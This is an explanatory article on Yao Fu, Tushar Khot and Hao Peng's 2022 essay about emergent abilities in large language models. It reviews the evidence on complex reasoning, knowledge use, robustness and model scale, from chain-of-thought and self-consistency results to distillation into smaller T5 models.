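# Yao Fu's 2022 essay on which language model abilities emerge with scale

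## The essay and the question it set out to answer

*A Closer Look at Large Language Models Emergent Abilities* is an essay on large language models that Fu, Khot and Peng (2022) completed on 20 November 2022. These programs learn from a huge body of text to predict the next word, and can then answer questions, translate or solve problems. Yao Fu, the lead author, was a doctoral student at the University of Edinburgh and wrote the essay with Tushar Khot and Hao Peng during an internship at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle. They asked whether researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds programs to handle human language, should stop training small models for particular tasks and instead write instructions and examples for very large ones. Their case rested on three abilities that they expected to find in large models but not in small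 ones: complex reasoning, reasoning with knowledge, and out-of-distribution robustness, which means performing well even on data that differ from the examples in a model's training or prompt.

### Training a model and prompting it

A language model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned. During training, the model predicts the next word in a text, and its parameters are adjusted slightly to bring the prediction closer to the actual word. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, according to Quanta Magazine. Its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion, and Google's PaLM, from 2022, had 540 billion. Researchers shorten these figures to 1.5B, 175B and 540B.

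Two measures of a language model's scale are its number of parameters and the computation used to train it, which is counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), or single steps of arithmetic. The two usually rise together within one family of models, but they don't always. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two DeepMind models, Chinchilla and Gopher. Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as Gopher, but its training took a similar amount of computation. A claim that some ability needs a model of a certain scale is therefore incomplete without a stated measure.

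Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on examples of a particular task. A researcher who wants to classify film reviews as favorable or unfavorable collects several thousand labeled reviews and trains the model on them. This changes the model's parameters and specializes it for that task. A researcher who also wants a model for translation fine-tunes another copy. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning with a wider aim, in which developers train the model on many tasks phrased as instructions so that it follows new ones. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one.

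In-context learning does not change the model's parameters. The user puts instructions or examples in the prompt, adds the new case, and lets the model continue the text. *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Wei and Tay, 2022) also illustrates this with film reviews. The prompt contains a labeled review followed by an unlabeled one, and the model supplies the missing label. Using a few such examples is called few-shot prompting. A single model can then handle any number of tasks, with a handful of examples replacing several thousand. However, because the parameters stay fixed, the results depend entirely on what the model learned in its original training.

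Chain-of-thought prompting is a kind of in-context learning for problems that take several steps. Suppose Claire makes an omelet with 3 eggs every morning. How many dozen eggs does she eat in 4 weeks? An ordinary few-shot prompt would pair a question like this with only the answer, 7. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a web article by the pseudonymous writer Architect (not the research paper of the same name), gives the version with the working shown. Claire eats 3 × 7 = 21 eggs a week, so in 4 weeks she eats 4 × 21 = 84 eggs, or 84 / 12 = 7 dozen. The model is given eight worked examples like this and then a new problem. If the method succeeds, the model writes out its own steps before it answers. One common explanation of why this helps is that each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts what comes next, so it can do one multiplication at a time instead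 of producing the answer all at once.

The omelet problem comes from GSM8K, a standard test of grade-school math word problems. Researchers score only the final answer, so a model that reaches 84 eggs and then divides by 10 gets no more credit than one that writes nonsense. This became important when other researchers began to ask how much emergence depends on the scoring method.

### What "emergent" means

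Wei and Tay worked at Google, and the paper they wrote with colleagues there and elsewhere gave the field its standard definition of an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack. Wei and colleagues adapted the idea from a general notion of emergence, in which quantitative changes in a system lead to qualitative changes in its behavior, and traced that notion to *More Is Different*, a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson.

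The definition is interesting because it contrasts with scaling laws, the regular curves along which language models improve as they grow. The best-known curves concern cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Researchers have followed such curves across more than seven orders of magnitude, and the curves are regular enough to forecast a large model's loss by training a few small models and extending the line.

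Scores on particular tasks sometimes behave in the same orderly way. On a log-linear curve, performance rises by a steady amount each time scale is multiplied by a fixed factor:

performance = *a* + *b* · log₁₀(scale)

As an invented example, if *b* is 5 percentage points and a model with 1B parameters scores 20%, then one with 10B scores 25% and one with 100B scores 30%. With an emergent ability, the scores would be more like 2%, 2% and 40%. Anyone who tested only the two smaller models would forecast 2% for the largest.

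Wei and colleagues collected dozens of cases that they interpreted in this second way. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, and then scores jumped at 13B parameters. Wei and colleagues called this kind of change a phase transition, a term from physics for an abrupt change in a system's overall behavior, such as freezing.

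They also applied the word "emergent" to prompting techniques that bring no benefit, or do harm, until the model is large enough. Chain-of-thought prompting is on their list for this reason. The test is whether a model does better with worked steps in its prompt than without them, rather than whether it beats guessing, as in the arithmetic case. The technique could therefore count as emergent even if a small model solved a fair number of problems, provided the worked steps helped only larger models.

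The word "emergent" implies that small models lack an ability, that the ability appears over a narrow range of scale, and that nobody could have foreseen it from the small models. The definition states only the first of these claims. In the best-known critique, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo say the other two, which they call sharpness and unpredictability, are what make emergent abilities interesting.

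An ability's absence from smaller models, its sudden appearance and its unpredictability are separate claims, and one can be true without the others. An ability might be missing below a certain size and then grow slowly over a thousandfold increase in scale. A change can also be sudden and still predictable, as when water freezes at a known temperature. Wei and colleagues nevertheless infer unpredictability from absence, arguing that because the ability is not there in smaller models, one cannot predict it simply by extrapolating their performance. This holds if the task score is the only thing to extrapolate, since scores at chance level show no trend. But some other measurement of the same small models might give a warning. Wei and colleagues found a candidate in cross-entropy loss, which on six tasks was already improving in models whose scores had not moved, although they could not use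 it to forecast where the jump would come. A year later, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei restated the position a little more softly, writing that emergence is "not easily predicted" from the scaling curves of smaller models.

Still, in at least one case, GPT-3's developers did fail to foresee what a larger model could do. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With a single example in its prompt, GPT-3 did no better than guessing, even at 175B parameters. Its developers suspected the model's design or the way they had trained it, and proposed building a model of similar size with a different design. Google's researchers later got above-chance results from PaLM, which had no such redesign. The improvement came between the 62B and 540B versions.

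Researchers still define emergent abilities in different ways, and the 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* has a section on these definitions. Fu's own later usage is looser than Wei's, because it would include an ability that improves perfectly smoothly with scale. Fu's doctoral thesis, *Improving Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), calls complex reasoning a typical ability that emerges with scaling, and explains this to mean that, with clean data and a stable training process, more computation makes stronger reasoning more likely.

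### The case for large models

Wei and Tay presented emergent abilities to a general audience on Google's research blog on 10 November 2022, ten days before Fu finished the essay. Fu thanks Tay in it for discussion and suggestions. The essay's first figure comes from Wei's earlier work on chain-of-thought prompting and plots GSM8K performance against model scale. Wei and Tay report that this prompting did not help smaller models on GSM8K, but the largest reached a solve rate of 57% with it.

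Fu, Khot and Peng wanted to add a justification for moving to large models. Some researchers had already made the move and, they conceded, may have felt no need for one. For everyone else, large models were expensive, hard to access and "potentially not as good" as the alternative. In 2022 a university group could fine-tune a small model on its own machines, but it could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's paid service and could not use PaLM at all. Fu and colleagues therefore thought that scientific rigor required "very explicit reasons" for the move, and they set out to examine what the emergent abilities are and what advantages they might bring.

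The essay argues that large language models have abilities that small ones probably lack, including complex reasoning, reasoning with knowledge and out-of-distribution robustness. These abilities come close to what the field had wanted for decades. If they exist only in large models, researchers who want them have to work with large models, and the way to use a large model is to prompt it. The paradigm may therefore shift from fine-tuning small models to in-context learning with large ones. The essay is cautious about both claims, describing the abilities as "likely" to exist only in large models and the paradigm shift as "potential". Architect's article, which covers the same three abilities and the same shift, makes the condition explicit. Research may turn toward better prompts and instruction tuning if prompting a large model consistently beats fine-tuning on both familiar and unfamiliar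 data.

Calling an ability "emergent" implies that smaller models lack it, that it appears abruptly at some size, and that its appearance is unpredictable. Fu's argument depends mainly on the first claim. A researcher choosing a model for next month's experiments has little reason to care about the other two, which matter much more to people forecasting what the next generation of models will do. Most of Fu's advice would still hold if emergence were shown to be gradual and predictable.

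The advice is more open to challenge over which models it compares. Researchers establish emergence by comparing large and small models under the same treatment, usually prompting. Recommending a change of method requires comparing a prompted large model with a fine-tuned small one, because fine-tuning is what the researcher would be giving up. A small model may fail completely when prompted with worked examples but do very well after training on a few thousand of them. The essay's conclusion depends on this second comparison at least as much as on the first, and the second result is more likely to change as people find better ways of training small models.

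Fu, Peng and Khot had a stake in prompting, one of the two methods. They had recently worked with two colleagues on complexity-based prompting, which improves large models' reasoning by choosing examples with more steps. That work gave them first-hand knowledge of what the method could do, and their research program stood to gain from the shift toward prompting.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, ten days after the date on the essay. By 11 December, Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) had finished a second essay, which tries to trace ChatGPT's abilities to their sources. The Chinese version of the first essay followed on 24 December. In a note added to that version, Fu dates the essay to "a month" before ChatGPT, although the gap was ten days. Fu recalls having realized that large models were a serious matter, and having written in the hope of drawing attention to the shift in research they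 might bring. Fu adds that ChatGPT then went online and caused a sensation, and that the paradigm changed from that point on.

The note is fair as history, but ChatGPT's success is weak evidence for the argument as the essay framed it, because ChatGPT is itself a fine-tuned model. In the thesis, Fu lists instruction tuning and learning from feedback among the stages of building ChatGPT and its main competitors, with in-context learning as the usual way of applying the finished model. Fine-tuning therefore continued, but much of it moved from researchers working on a single task to companies building models for everyone.

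## Evidence for the three abilities, then and since

Fu, Khot and Peng drew on experiments that they and other groups had run in 2021 and 2022. Most compared a prompted large model with a fine-tuned one, but the models usually differed in training data as well as in size and method. So even when the large model did better, its size may not have been the reason.

### Complex reasoning

The essay's leading example is PaLM's score on GSM8K. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) prompted the 540B model with eight worked examples they had written by hand. PaLM solved 56.9% of the problems, compared with 17.9% when the examples gave only the answers. (Architect's article gives 56.6%, a negligible difference.) Because a right answer can come from bad reasoning, Wei and colleagues also read 50 correct solutions by LaMDA, another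 Google model, with 137B parameters, and found that at most two had reached the answer by luck.

OpenAI set the record that PaLM beat. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues created GSM8K for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). It contains 8,500 problems that each take two to eight steps and that a bright middle school student should be able to solve. After they fine-tuned GPT-3 on 7,500 of the problems with written solutions, the 175B model solved about 35% of the test problems.

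To improve on this, Cobbe and colleagues trained a second model, the verifier, to judge solutions. They first fine-tuned a generator briefly and had it write 100 solutions to every training problem. They labeled each solution by whether its final answer was right, and trained the verifier to predict the label. At test time, the generator wrote 100 solutions to each new problem, and the one the verifier rated highest was used as the answer. With a 175B generator and a 175B verifier, the score rose to 55%.

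PaLM's lead over that system was therefore about two percentage points. The test set has some 1,300 problems, so chance could move either score by a point or more, and it is safer to call the result a tie. It was still impressive, because PaLM had seen eight examples instead of 7,500 and wrote one solution instead of 100. But the comparison is odd evidence for large models over small ones, because the fine-tuned system was itself very large, and PaLM had different training data as well as three times as many parameters. The result mainly shows that prompting had caught up with fine-tuning on this test.

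Better evidence came two months later from a method called self-consistency. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, kept the eight worked examples but had the model solve each problem 40 times, with some randomness in its choice of words. They then took a majority vote over the final answers. If *a*ᵢ is the answer from attempt *i*, the method picks the *a* that maximizes

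Σᵢ **1**(*a*ᵢ = *a*)

where **1** equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. In one of their problems, Henry rides 60 miles, stops after 20 miles and stops again 15 miles before the end. How far apart are the stops? When PaLM always chose the likeliest next word, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Among the random attempts, one subtracted both distances from 60 and another located the second stop at mile 45, and both arrived at 25.

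This can work even when most attempts are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time. In 40 attempts, about 12 would give the right answer, and if the 28 wrong ones are spread over many different numbers, the right answer still gets the most votes. The vote fails when the model keeps making the same mistake.

Self-consistency raised PaLM's score from 56.5% to 74.4% with no further training. It uses 40 times as much computation per problem, although Wang and colleagues found that five or ten attempts bring most of the gain. The verifier system, which scored 55%, also chose among many attempts, so comparing it with the 74.4% result is fairer than the original comparison, and prompting did clearly better.

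A month before the essay, its authors published *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2022), which tested their rule of choosing the worked examples with the most steps. The eight they used for GSM8K averaged nine steps each, against 3.4 for the handwritten set. With Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on computer code, this raised the score from 61.0% to 66.6%. They also had the model attempt each problem 50 times and took a vote among only the longest attempts, typically 30 or 40. Nearly all the gain here came from the choice of examples, which raised Codex's score from 74.6% to 82.6% with all 50 attempts counted. Restricting the vote added another 0.3 points.

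Examples with more steps also make the prompt longer, and the length might be the real cause of the gain. Fu and colleagues checked this by comparing eight nine-step examples with 24 three-step examples, for a total of 72 steps in each prompt. The nine-step examples scored 58.5% on a validation set of 200 problems and the three-step ones 51%. A prompt with more text but fewer steps scored 57%, only three problems behind the nine-step examples. On MathQA, another set of math problems, that gap was much wider, at 11.5 points. Changing "Q:" to "Question:", which should be irrelevant, raised validation accuracy on GSM8K by 4 points, close to the 5.5 gained from longer examples.

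None of these gains came from a larger model. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their fine-tuning results and estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80% of GSM8K. A year later, Fu and colleagues passed 80% with a 175B model.

A large model was evidently not enough by itself, and how it was trained mattered at least as much as the prompt. Wang and colleagues gave the same worked examples to two versions of Codex, both of which they list at 175B parameters. The older version solved 14.6% of GSM8K problems and the newer one solved 60.1%. If the listed sizes are right, OpenAI's changes to the training raised the score by about 45 points without making the model larger, a bigger gain than PaLM got from seeing worked steps.

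Fu and colleagues cite a cleaner comparison by Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues, in which the same large model did better at multi-step reasoning when prompted than when fine-tuned. Differences in size or original training therefore can't explain the result, which supports the essay's advice for anyone who already has a large model. The comparison doesn't show whether a smaller model would have been good enough.

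Few people now doubt that large models can do this kind of reasoning. In a 2025 thesis, Fu describes frontier models as saturating even Olympiad-level tests, meaning that their scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish between the models. Fu adds that open-source models were catching up.

### Reasoning with knowledge

The second ability is answering questions that depend on facts not in the prompt. Earlier systems often looked these facts up in a collection of documents or in a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. According to Architect's article, GPT-3 matched or beat fine-tuned systems on several question-answering tests using only its stored knowledge. This makes the system simpler, but the stored knowledge may be outdated or noisy, according to the same article.

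This claim is more modest than the one about mathematics, and the evidence for it is mixed. In *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) compared Codex, given 16 example questions with answers and no documents, with a small BERT model that others had fine-tuned to extract answers from passages found by a search component. Codex scored much higher on the trivia questions of TriviaQA (73.6% to 56.8%). It scored slightly lower on Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches (40.6% to 41.5%), and lower on SQuAD, whose answers are phrases from Wikipedia (20.2% to 24.1%).

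The same comparison includes Atlas, an 11B model that also retrieves documents. Atlas scored slightly higher than the large model answering from memory on both tests for which Si and colleagues give its score, with 42.4% on Natural Questions and 74.5% on TriviaQA. With retrieval, a model with a sixteenth of the parameters could thus answer as many questions as the larger model, whose advantage was that it needed no search component.

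Results on commonsense questions, which ask about everyday situations, are also mixed. On CommonsenseQA, Wang and colleagues' best result from prompting was 81.5%, with voting, below the earlier record of 91.2% set by a much smaller fine-tuned model that drew on outside knowledge sources. On the harder part of a set of school science questions, prompted PaLM scored 88.7%, compared with 75.0% for the best fine-tuned system.

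Si and colleagues also tested whether a model with outdated knowledge can take in new information. They collected questions that the large model had answered correctly from memory, then added to each a passage edited to replace the right answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another city. On Natural Questions, the large model followed the passage for 85% of the items and gave its remembered answer for 4.5%. A fine-tuned 770M model with a search component followed the passage only 33% of the time.

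Outdated knowledge can therefore be corrected, but only if someone supplies the correction. Si and colleagues addressed this weakness by adding a search component to the large model, which was supposed to make such a component unnecessary. The model's scores rose on all three question-answering tests, with the largest gain on SQuAD, from 20.2% to 34.0%.

The conflicting passages also provide a rough test of the effect of size. Of two GPT-3 models from the same series, the 6.7B one followed the passage in 40% of cases and the 175B one in 58%. Codex, also at 175B, reached 85%, so changing the kind of training brought a larger improvement than a 26-fold increase in parameters. The test measures how readily a model follows a passage over a fact it has memorized. It doesn't measure how many facts the model holds, but Si and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who found that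 larger models memorize more of their training text.

Questions that need both facts and reasoning were hard even for the largest models of 2022. HotpotQA has questions that take at least two steps, such as finding out who directed a film and then where that person was born. Codex answered 18.0% exactly right when it gave only answers and 25.2% when it wrote out its steps. When Si and colleagues then supplied the first sub-question, written by a person, the score rose to 30.0%. When they also supplied the answer to that sub-question, the score reached 44.3%. The sub-question added about 5 points and its answer about 14 more, which suggests that recall held the model back more than planning did. The 14-point gain somewhat overstates the role of recall, though, because supplying the first answer also does part of the reasoning.

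### Robustness to unfamiliar data

A fine-tuned model can do well on a test by learning peculiarities of its training data. Suppose a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In its training data, when two sentences share most of their words, one usually does follow from the other, so the model can score well by counting shared words. It will then wrongly accept that "the judge thanked the lawyer" follows from "the lawyer thanked the judge." The essay's third claim is that prompted large models perform better than fine-tuned models when such patterns no longer hold, and Si and colleagues supplied the main evidence.

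They tested three kinds of change. In the first, the questions came from different kinds of text than the examples. In the second, other researchers had altered the inputs, either to trick models or to change the right answer with small edits. In the third, shortcuts like the one with shared words no longer worked on the test sets. Codex saw eight or 16 examples from the original data, while RoBERTa, with 123M or 354M parameters, had been fine-tuned on all of that data.

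| Change | Shifted test set | RoBERTa: original → shifted | Codex: original → shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of text | MRQA | 81.6 → 62.1 | 79.8 → 77.2 |
| Inputs altered to mislead | AdvGLUE | 91.7 → 51.7 | 84.2 → 69.3 |
| Small edits that change the answer | Contrast Sets | 86.1 → 71.1 | 85.5 → 80.0 |
| Broken shortcut, inference | HANS | 89.1 → 77.1 | 77.6 → 75.3 |
| Broken shortcut, paraphrase | PAWS | 89.0 → 39.5 | 83.5 → 73.7 |

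Codex lost less accuracy in every row. In four of the five, it also scored higher on the shifted data, by a very large margin on PAWS, where RoBERTa scored below 50%. The exception is HANS, where Codex dropped only 2.3 points and RoBERTa dropped 12, but RoBERTa still scored higher, 77.1% to 75.3%, and so was the better choice for data like HANS.

A model that starts with a low score can easily show only a small drop. One that guesses at random on a two-way choice scores about 50% before and after the shift, so its score doesn't drop. The score on the shifted data is what matters to a user, and on that measure the evidence for prompting is good but not uniform.

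Size is only one possible cause of the smaller drops. Codex had about 1,400 times as many parameters as the smaller RoBERTa, but it also had different training data and a different design, and it learned the tasks from a prompt instead of by fine-tuning. Si and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which of these differences was responsible. Finding out would require testing a prompted small model and a fine-tuned large one on the same data. Fine-tuning could plausibly explain RoBERTa's larger drops, since a model has more chances to learn a source's quirks from thousands of examples than from the eight in a prompt.

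Codex's results on the MRQA questions fit this explanation well. It scored 77.2% on the new kinds of text whether its examples came from the old kinds or the new. Si and colleagues suggest that the model mostly uses the examples to identify the task and learns little from them about the data. An experiment by Wang and colleagues also supports this. When they replaced the numbers in the worked examples with random ones, making the arithmetic nonsense, LaMDA's score on GSM8K fell only from 17.1% to 14.9%.

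But the choice of examples can hurt accuracy. Fu and colleagues report that Codex scored 29.3% on MathQA with handwritten examples from outside the data set, and 40.5% with random examples from MathQA's own training data. Si and colleagues found a larger drop on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. Some BBQ questions don't contain enough information to settle the answer, and the right response is that one cannot tell. With a balanced mix of examples, Codex got 76.0% of the answerable questions right. When all eight examples were unanswerable questions with correct labels, Codex learned to answer that it could not tell, and its score on the answerable questions fell to 13.2%, below the 43.2% it got with no examples.

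The third ability is supposed to prevent this kind of failure, in which the data differ from the prompt. Prompted models in 2022 performed well on new subject matter but much less well when the examples were misleading about what the answers would be. Fine-tuned models have the same weakness, but a user who writes only eight examples can cause it by accident.

One of the mathematics tests Wei and colleagues used was SVAMP, a set of word problems with varied structures. PaLM solved 79.0% of the problems with chain-of-thought prompting and 69.4% without it, while the best fine-tuned system solved 57.4%. Most of PaLM's lead therefore did not depend on chain-of-thought prompting.

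Wei and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to isolating the effect of model size. Models had to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Lady Gaga" gives "ya." The worked examples all used two-word names. On new two-word names, PaLM 540B was right 99% of the time and PaLM 62B 85%. On four-word names, the larger model fell less, to 63.0%, while the smaller one fell to 13.4%. Both models came from the same family and received the same prompt, but the researchers caution that larger models are usually trained with more computation too.

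## How large a model must be, and what matters besides size

In the November 2022 essay, Fu, Khot and Peng gave two model sizes at which chain-of-thought prompting starts to help, and Architect's article gives the same figures. At about 62B parameters, a model does better when it writes out its steps than when it answers directly. At about 175B, a model prompted this way does better than a fine-tuned 11B model. The essay's advice depends more on the 175B figure, because researchers in 2022 were choosing between prompting a large model and fine-tuning a small one.

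### Where the thresholds come from

The 62B figure matches GSM8K results that Wei and colleagues collected for several families of models. The scores are percentages of problems solved.

| Model | Parameters | Answers only | With worked steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8B | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62B | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| LaMDA | 420M | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| LaMDA | 8B | 3.2 | 1.6 |
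| LaMDA | 68B | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137B | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 350M | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7B | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175B | 15.6 | 46.9 |

Adding worked steps to the prompt slightly lowered PaLM's score at 8B and roughly tripled it at 62B and 540B. Wei and colleagues found that the small models wrote fluent but illogical steps. Mid-sized models made subtler mistakes. In one problem, four schools each send two basketball teams of five players, with a coach for each team. PaLM 62B counted 40 players but added only four coaches and answered 44. PaLM 540B counted two coaches per school and reached the correct answer, 48.

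Google tested only three sizes of PaLM, so the threshold could lie anywhere between 8B and 62B. PaLM's scores with worked steps have no flat stretch. They rise log-linearly, by about 29 points per tenfold increase in parameters, both from 8B to 62B and from 62B to 540B. This trend can't continue far below 8B, because the score would reach zero at around 6B. The evidence for a long flat stretch comes from the other two families, whose scores stayed below 3% at every size up to 8B.

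The threshold also varies between model families and tasks. Worked steps added 20 points to PaLM's score but 2.5 to that of a LaMDA model of nearly the same size. They still slightly lowered PaLM 62B's score on SVAMP, from 48.2% to 46.7%, but raised even PaLM 8B's score from 55.1% to 75.2% on a test of judging whether sentences about sports are plausible. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists abilities and the model in which each appeared. For example, the ability to retrieve information from documents stored in the model's parameters appeared in an 11B T5, while the ability to benefit from explanations in the prompt appeared in the 280B Gopher.

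The 175B threshold does not apply to every task either. In *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?*, Yang (2023) compared prompting with fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. A fine-tuned 11B T5 model beat few-shot-prompted PaLM 540B on every test, mostly by a wide margin. Yang therefore recommended trying a fine-tuned 11B model first for classification tasks.

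### Large models without the abilities

Fu, Khot and Peng did not think size was enough. They cited two openly available models as counterexamples, Meta's OPT-175B and the multilingual BLOOM-176B, which were as large as GPT-3 but lacked the expected abilities.

Training computation doesn't explain the difference any better. A common estimate is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model reads in training. With the token counts Yang gives, GPT-3 and OPT both come to about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, and BLOOM to slightly more, at 3.9 × 10²³. PaLM, at 2.5 × 10²⁴, had about eight times as much as GPT-3.

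Yang looked for the cause in the training data and the training runs. OpenAI and Google had used a classifier to remove low-quality text, and the developers of OPT and BLOOM had not. OPT trained on 300B tokens from a collection of only 180B, so much of its text was repeated, while GPT-3 trained on 300B from a collection of 500B. BLOOM's data relied heavily on academic datasets. OPT's training was also unstable. Its developers repeatedly restarted it and changed settings midway, and they stored numbers in a format that handles sudden large values poorly.

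These explanations are plausible, but they come from comparing published descriptions. Testing any one of them would have required training another model of that size, which Yang estimated would take at least two months on about 1,000 of the best graphics processors then available.

Yang judged OPT a failure because it fell short of the results published for the original GPT-3. Two months before Yang's post, Fu and colleagues had written that OPT might be a good enough approximation of that model, and that it looked poor mainly in comparison with OpenAI's newer models. They said that the original GPT-3, like OPT, couldn't do chain-of-thought reasoning, so OPT may have been missing something that OpenAI added later.

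### What OpenAI added to GPT-3

In *How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, Fu, Peng and Khot (December 2022) tried to work out where the GPT models' abilities came from. OpenAI had published only parts of the models' development history, so they pieced together the rest from its papers, its documentation and the models' behavior.

| When | Model | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Trained a 175B model on 300B tokens of text |
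| 2021 | First Codex | Fine-tuned a 12B variant of GPT-3 on code |
| Early 2022 | text-davinci-001 | Applied instruction tuning |
| April–July 2022 | code-davinci-002 | Combined text, code and probably instructions |
| May–June 2022 | text-davinci-002 | Applied instruction tuning to code-davinci-002 |
| November 2022 | text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT | Added human feedback |

Code-davinci-002 is the newer Codex model, which did very well on GSM8K. Human feedback here means reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind people prefer.

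Fu and colleagues credited pretraining with fluent writing, basic knowledge of the world and in-context learning, though they admitted that the source of in-context learning was "still elusive." They thought the 175B parameters served to store knowledge, and cited a large evaluation by Percy Liang and colleagues in which scores on knowledge tasks rose with model size. They credited instruction tuning with the ability to follow instructions and handle new tasks, and RLHF with longer, more balanced answers and with declining questions beyond the model's knowledge. They suggested that complex reasoning probably came from training on code.

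They also rated how well supported some of their claims were. They called it a conclusion that instruction tuning leads to success on new tasks, because at least four papers supported it. They called it a hypothesis that training on code produced reasoning, because the evidence was favorable but not strong enough. They called it an educated guess that the newer models had a different and larger base than GPT-3. The guess rested on clues such as training data that ran to 2021 and a prompt limit of 8,192 tokens instead of 2,048, which would have been hard to achieve by adapting the old model. If the guess is right, some of the newer Codex's advantage on GSM8K may have come from size after all.

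The evidence that training on code helps models reason in steps came from comparing models. GPT-3 had no training on code and could not reason in steps. The instruction-tuned text-davinci-001 could do so only poorly, which was evidence against instruction tuning as the cause. PaLM, which trained on some code, and code-davinci-002, which trained on a great deal, both reasoned well. A program also resembles a worked solution, because it breaks a task into steps. But these models differed in many other ways, and Fu and colleagues wrote that they had no hard evidence that code was the cause. Yang gave BLOOM as a counterexample, since it trained on code and was still bad at chain-of-thought reasoning.

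Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025), who cite the guess that code is the source of reasoning, tested the effect of code in pretraining more directly. They used permutation tests, which shuffle results between conditions to estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. Adding code made performance vary more from task to task and raised scores on the top quarter of tasks. Code evidently helps with some tasks, but this is a much weaker claim than the guess.

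The December essay also casts doubt on the GPT-3 rows in the GSM8K table. Wei and colleagues used models from OpenAI's 001 series for the three smaller sizes, but for 175B they used text-davinci-002, which according to Fu derives from a model trained extensively on code. The jump from 2.4% to 46.9% therefore reflects both a 26-fold increase in size and a change in training, and it is unclear how much each contributed. LaMDA's scores, which don't have this problem, rise far less steeply.

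### Teaching small models to reason

In January 2023, Fu, Peng and colleagues tested how far training could make up for size. In *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*, they distilled the reasoning of code-davinci-002 into Google's T5 models, which had between 250M and 11B parameters. They suspected that small models do badly because they spread their limited capacity over many tasks, and that concentrating it on one task would help.

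They had the large model write 40 solutions to each of about 7,000 GSM8K training problems and kept those with the right final answer, about 130,000 in all. The small models then learned to imitate the teacher's probabilities for each next token as well as its choice of words. In the usual notation, this means minimizing

Σ *p*(*w*) log [*p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*)]

over the possible next tokens *w*, where *p* is the teacher's probability and *q* the student's. OpenAI's service revealed only the five likeliest tokens at each step, so Fu and colleagues set the rest to zero. The two models also divide words into different fragments, and the researchers wrote an alignment program to match them up. Learning the probabilities made training faster than learning from the text alone, but the final scores were similar.

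Most of the experiments began with FlanT5, a version of T5 that Google had instruction-tuned. The researchers tested the models on GSM8K, on three other sets of arithmetic problems (MultiArith, ASDiv and SVAMP), and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 26 varied, difficult reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the score before and after distillation.

| FlanT5 size | GSM8K | Mean of the other three math sets | BIG-Bench Hard, with steps | BIG-Bench Hard, answers only |
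|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250M | 3.0 → 13.4 | 5.0 → 21.6 | 25.9 → 0.1 | 24.2 → 3.1 |
| 760M | 6.9 → 20.2 | 10.0 → 27.6 | 30.9 → 0.3 | 30.3 → 6.5 |
| 3B | 13.5 → 22.4 | 20.8 → 31.5 | 35.8 → 0.0 | 39.9 → 3.2 |
| 11B | 16.1 → 27.1 | 42.6 → 45.4 | 41.8 → 0.0 | 47.4 → 19.6 |

Distillation improved every model's score on GSM8K, and the 11B model came within three points of PaLM 62B. The gains carried over to problems from outside GSM8K, though these used similar arithmetic with different objects, such as dogs instead of apples. The largest model improved least on these problems, and its SVAMP score fell by 4.1 points. Fu and colleagues note that the distilled 11B model averaged 40.8% across the four math sets, compared with 35.9% for the 137B LaMDA. But FlanT5 already averaged 36.0% before distillation, about the same as LaMDA.

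The models got better at mathematics but worse at nearly everything else. Their chain-of-thought scores on BIG-Bench Hard collapsed within the first 10,000 or 20,000 training examples, before their mathematics had improved much. Some of the benchmark's tasks are yes-or-no questions, on which a model could score far above zero by guessing. A score of 0 therefore probably means that the model had stopped producing usable answers, and it may be a poor measure of how much reasoning ability was left.

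The format of the training data also mattered. Models trained on questions without examples gradually lost the ability to learn from examples in a prompt, while models trained with examples before each question could afterward answer with or without them.

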